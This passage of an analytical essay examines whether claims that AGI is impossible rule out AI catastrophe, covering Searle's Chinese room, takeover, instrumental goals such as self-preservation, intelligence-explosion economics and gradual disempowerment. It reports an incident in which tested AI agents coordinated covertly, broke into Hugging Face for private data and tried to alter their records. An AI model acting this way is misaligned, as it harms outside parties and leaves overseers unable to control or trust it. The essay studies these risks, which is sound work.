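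Ability alone is still poor evidence of consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions they entered. They present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate. In the model, evidence about a system's fine internal organisation also counted for more than evidence about its behaviour.

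The evidence seems to me to favour the view that no task, judged by its results, requires consciousness. Machines have taken over one activity after another that was thought to require it, including proving theorems and working out the rules of unfamiliar games. They may have succeeded because they are conscious, but nobody has had to assume so to build them or explain their success. Someone who disagrees could name a task and predict that no machine without consciousness will ever do it, but testing that prediction would require a way to tell which machines are conscious.

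### Why the Chinese room sets no limit on ability

Searle begins with a program whose answers nobody can tell from a native speaker's, and asks whether anything understands them. His argument therefore doesn't predict that machines will fall short of human abilities. If programs could never answer so well, he would have had a much simpler objection to strong AI. He wrote that a system could duplicate a Chinese speaker's "input and output capabilities" and still not understand Chinese. He also allowed that a robot might behave so much like a person that people could not resist crediting it with a mind until they learned that it was following a program.

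The same holds for everything else a computer might do. If a program without understanding designs a bridge, its lack of understanding doesn't change whether a bridge built to that design will stand. Searle later dismissed fears of an AI takeover because computers have no beliefs or desires, but his argument needs a further premise about how a machine without them would behave.

Some people add the premise that a machine without understanding will eventually reveal that lack through a foolish mistake. This suspicion is reasonable, since language models have made many such mistakes. But it is a claim about performance, which people can test by giving machines harder and less familiar problems. The Chinese room does not support it, because the man with the rulebook never makes a mistake that reveals his lack of understanding.

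## Whether AI catastrophe depends on machines that match human intelligence

Some people who think machines can never match human intelligence conclude that nobody needs to fear an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future.

1. Only AGI could cause such a catastrophe.
2. AGI is impossible.
3. Therefore AI will not cause such a catastrophe.

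The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most of the debate has been about whether AGI is impossible, but the claim that only AGI could cause a catastrophe is at least as doubtful.

### From no AGI to no danger

Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. As Rapaport reconstructs their reasoning, a machine that cannot equal human intelligence cannot exceed it either, so the "Singularity" is impossible and machines "will not inherit the earth". *Why machines will still not rule the world* treats as hyperbole the fear that evil, hyperintelligent AI systems will switch off mankind. The University at Buffalo's press release about the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), adds the argument that every use of AI rests on human intentions, even if the intention is to produce random outputs,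 so there can be no "machine will" and no machine that breaks away from humanity.

Rapaport uses "singularity" to mean the point at which an AGI exceeds human intelligence, which machines cannot reach if AGI is impossible. In the press release, it means the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable, and a program can become uncontrollable without being intelligent. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far more aggressively than he had intended and disrupted thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The program depended on human intentions in that Morris wrote it, but he could not stop it once he had released it.

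Landgrebe and Smith also accept that machines can beat people at some things. In the press release, Smith says that machine learning can outperform humans in "completely rule-determined confined settings". Computers and their software follow explicit rules, so by their account a machine might surpass any human at breaking into them.

People who doubt that machines can match human intelligence think AI systems fail when circumstances differ from the training data, which suggests that an army or a power company relying on such systems would be taking a serious risk. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites the American firm Knight Capital. In 2012 the firm's faulty trading software made millions of unwanted trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.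 The loss fell far short of a catastrophe, and most accidents of this sort stay within one firm. Still, Ragnar Fjelland's position, that computers will never have general intelligence but may rule the world anyway, is consistent.

### Searle against Bostrom

Searle bases his reassurance on the Chinese room argument. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them while pursuing some other goal. Searle replied roughly as follows.

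1. A machine could set out to destroy humanity by itself only if it had a real motive.
2. Nothing without consciousness has real motives.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. Therefore no computer will set out to destroy humanity by itself.

Searle agreed that consciousness does not matter if a computer only has to fly aircraft, drive cars or win at chess. He also accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine interprets him as accepting the danger that people will misuse computers, as they can any other tool. Searle ruled out only a machine that turns on people of its own accord, because in that case "the malicious motivation should be real".

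But Bostrom's machine has no malice. In his favourite example, someone programs it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it gets rid of people because they would try to interfere. His definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open whether the machine is conscious. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, he adds that "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his book. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, likewise argues that a computer that drives cars or runs the world economy can endanger people through its behaviour, whatever happens inside it.

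Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained how harm could come from a goal that has nothing to do with people. If a system's objective depends on only some of the things it controls, the system will often push the rest to an extreme. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town, and its designers told it only to maximise the factory's output. If more water always means more output, the factory gets all 100 units and the town gets none. This requires no hostility towards the town, only that the designers forgot to include its needs. Russell added that a capable enough system would try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

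In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants all of Searle's claims about consciousness but still rejects his conclusion. He uses "z-desire" (z for zombie) for whatever plays the part of a desire in a machine that feels nothing. A chess program that adjusts how highly it rates different positions by playing against itself may come to favour putting both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. A human opponent has to deal with those rooks whether the program has a desire or only a z-desire, and Häggström thinks the same would be true for people facing a machine with a z-desire to wipe them out.

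This seems to answer Searle completely, but the chess example has a limit that Häggström does not discuss. The program considers only moves on the board, so it never tries to bribe the referee or stop anyone from switching it off. A z-desire becomes dangerous to humanity only in a system that models the wider world and can act on it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected, without appealing to consciousness, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and accused the pessimists of projecting the ambitions of domineering men onto machines. MIRI agrees that intelligence and final goals are separate, but replies that machines with very different goals can need the same means. A machine calculating digits of π and a machine making paperclips could both use more computers, and both would do worse if someone turned them off. This is a good reason to worry about a powerful machine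 with an unlimited goal, but it doesn't show whether training real AI systems produces such goals, which researchers can only find out by studying the systems.

### What each scenario requires

How much intelligence a catastrophe would need depends on how it came about.

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at this work, so progress becomes dramatically faster. Good expected this to happen once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, and Bostrom expected it soon after the first AGI. But AI research uses only some human abilities, so a machine that couldn't do housework, for example, could still speed it up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI research and development (R&D) is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success,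 so companies may automate it before most other work.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody can choose what goals AI systems end up pursuing, because companies grow the systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They argue that a superintelligence would then take the resources it needed for its own goals, and people would be unable to stop it. By superintelligence they mean a machine that beats people at almost every mental task, which requires more than AGI. A less capable system would struggle to take over, because it would face governments, companies and individuals who kept changing their tactics. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine can handle that kind of environment. If they are right, a takeover is very unlikely.

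In cases of misuse, a terrorist or hostile state supplies the motive and the common sense, so the machine only has to help with the steps that the attackers find hard, such as designing a pathogen or finding a weakness in a computer network. According to Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person after another. In computer security, they think defenders may be able to keep up, since both sides can work at the speed of AI. People disagree about how much help today's systems would give an attacker, but the answer does not depend on whether machines can match an average adult at everything else.

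*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives, without an attack or a hostile machine. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to consider what people want. That reason weakens as AI systems fill more of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the competency involved in gradual loss of control as "variable". It also describes a possible outcome in which people who have lost their jobs to AI cannot afford what they need to survive.

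How much control people lost would still depend on what machines could do. If machines did 90 per cent of all work but could never do the rest, the people in the remaining jobs would have considerable bargaining power, while everyone else might have very little. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A permanent barrier to progress would therefore make them less plausible, although the damage might already be serious by the time AI reached it.

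A few futures depend on copied brains. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines emulated people who can be copied as easily as software, and who soon become so numerous that wages fall to roughly the cost of running one more copy. That is far below what a biological human needs to live on. Hanson is fairly relaxed about this world, but anyone without savings or investments would be in serious trouble. Häggström adds that a copy could do whatever the original person might have done, including forming a wish, or at least a z-wish, to wipe out humanity.

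The next table lists the elements that critics say machines can never have and shows whether lacking each one would prevent the scenario.

| Scenario | Uncomputable insight | The brain's full biological detail | Ability to cope with an open-ended world | A living body | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Only if AI research needs it | No | Might confine it to a few fields | No | No |
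| Takeover by a system with its own goals | No | No | Probably | No, but the system would need people or robots to act for it | No |
| Biological or cyber attack by people using AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradual loss of control over institutions | No | No | Would limit how far it went | Would protect some physical jobs | No |
| Copied brains | Yes | Yes, if a copy needs it and nobody can supply it | Yes | Yes, unless a simulated body is enough | No |

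The entries for consciousness assume that no task requires it, but consciousness could still affect how bad some outcomes would be. A world of overworked brain copies could contain an enormous amount of suffering if the copies can feel. If they cannot, and they had replaced everyone, the world would contain nobody able to feel anything.

A machine does not need uncomputable insight, such as the ability to see that its own Gödel sentence is true, to write malicious software or replace a clerk. Penrose thinks this insight underlies all human understanding, in which case AI research might need it too. But machines have produced new mathematics, and no one has shown that they have this insight.

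Landgrebe and Smith's argument, and the claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data, concern the ability to cope with an open-ended world. If machines lacked this ability, that would reassure people more than the lack of any other ability in the table, but it would not reduce the danger of deliberate attacks. In the table, a machine also either has an ability or lacks it completely, yet a machine that coped with most new situations could make considerable progress before it met one it couldn't handle.

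### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate. They gained access to the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

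The incident is direct evidence that AI systems can do unauthorised harm without being AGI. Chan and colleagues say that today's systems still cannot complete some tasks at all and often need people to step in. The incident also shows that the principle that every AI application rests on human intentions offers little protection. People at OpenAI intended to run a test, and the agents acted well outside its scope. The harm to Hugging Face would have been the same even if the agents had only z-intentions.

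The incident does not show that the agents hated people or wanted power, because a system aiming only for a good test score might also look for information outside the test and hide its source. The agents' records might reveal more about their aims, but should be read with some caution because the agents tried to alter them.

The Hugging Face incident is not evidence that AI systems could survive for long outside a company's computers, or defeat people who were trying to shut them down. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so it is less surprising that they went wrong by hacking than it would have been if they had been doing someone's accounts. The damage was also tiny compared with a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that AGI is impossible can accept everything that happened at Hugging Face, but can't reasonably infer from that impossibility that AI systems will stay within the limits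 people set for them.

### Doubts that need no impossibility claim

There are better reasons to doubt the catastrophe scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Developers have to turn a better model into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work to benefit from it. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors.

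Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers will insist on evidence of safety. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system with no access to money, laboratories or weapons has little power, and people can decide how much to give it.

This view has an advantage over the impossibility arguments because it does not need revising each time a machine passes another test. But Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits hospitals and factories much better than it fits AI companies using their own systems, where nobody outside the company has to adopt anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in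 May 2026.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating after such automation, without any increase in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Good wrote that if an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and AI systems may have to wait for experiments, data or people.

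Their calculation is based on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI leads to more research, and more research produces better algorithms.

1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index.
2. In recent years research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They infer that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient.
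3. The loop therefore sustains an acceleration only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by more than 1 per cent. That works out at 1/0.065, or about 15 per cent for each point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. The engineers would need to have become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

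They do not treat this as a permanent limit, because the gain from each point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had increased a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration would probably begin with tasks that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve very quickly at making its own algorithms more efficient and much more slowly at most paid work.

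Chan and colleagues take the prospect more seriously. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems would be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

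Much of Chan and colleagues' case depends on r, the return to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even after AI systems have taken over all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on past progress in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

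Other factors may well slow AI progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence about computing power "mixed" because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Training a new model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence of how much that would slow progress. They also lack data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

The two papers disagree less about the present than their tone suggests. Cunningham and colleagues in effect use a return to research of 1. With a return of 1.2, their threshold would fall from 15 to about 13 per cent a point, and with 1.9 it would fall to about 8 per cent, which is less than the 9 per cent they estimate for recent models. This comparison is rough, because the papers may not measure research effort in the same way, but it shows that the existing data cannot support a confident forecast in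 either direction. Forecasts could improve if AI companies published what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems, and how quickly their algorithms are improving. Landgrebe and Smith do not list comparable measurements that would show how close machines are to the limit.

### Possible does not mean likely

Even if human-level machines are possible, they will not necessarily bring disaster. For that to happen, someone has to build such a machine, it has to pursue something harmful or serve a person who does, and everyone's attempts to control it have to fail. Any of Chalmers's defeaters could interrupt this sequence. Cunningham and colleagues mention one that is already having some effect, local opposition to data centres, which led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Despite their concern, Chan and colleagues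 allow that machines may surpass people in a few fields long before they do so in general, which would give society more time to respond. They add that AI could speed up safety research.

A hypothetical example shows how much an argument that AGI is impossible can change an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose Maria assumes that AGI is possible. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will build it this century, a 40 per cent chance that it would then be used for harm or pursue harmful goals itself, and a 50 per cent chance that attempts to stop it would then fail. She therefore puts the risk of a catastrophe that requires AGI at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. She puts the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, from less general AI at 2 per cent. Maria then reads Landgrebe and Smith and becomes 30 per cent confident that AGI is impossible.

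| Illustrative figures, not estimates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that requires AGI | 10% | 0.7 × 10% = 7% |
| Catastrophe that does not require AGI | 2% | 2% |
| Total, if the two never happen together | 12% | 9% |

Her AGI-dependent risk falls by 30 per cent, from 10 to 7 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent in this way, she would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that AGI is impossible. The other risk would stay at 2 per cent even if she were certain.

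Maria could also easily count the reduction twice. If her original 50 per cent already allowed for the possibility that nobody can build AGI, she should lower it only to the extent that Landgrebe and Smith have made her more doubtful that anyone can.
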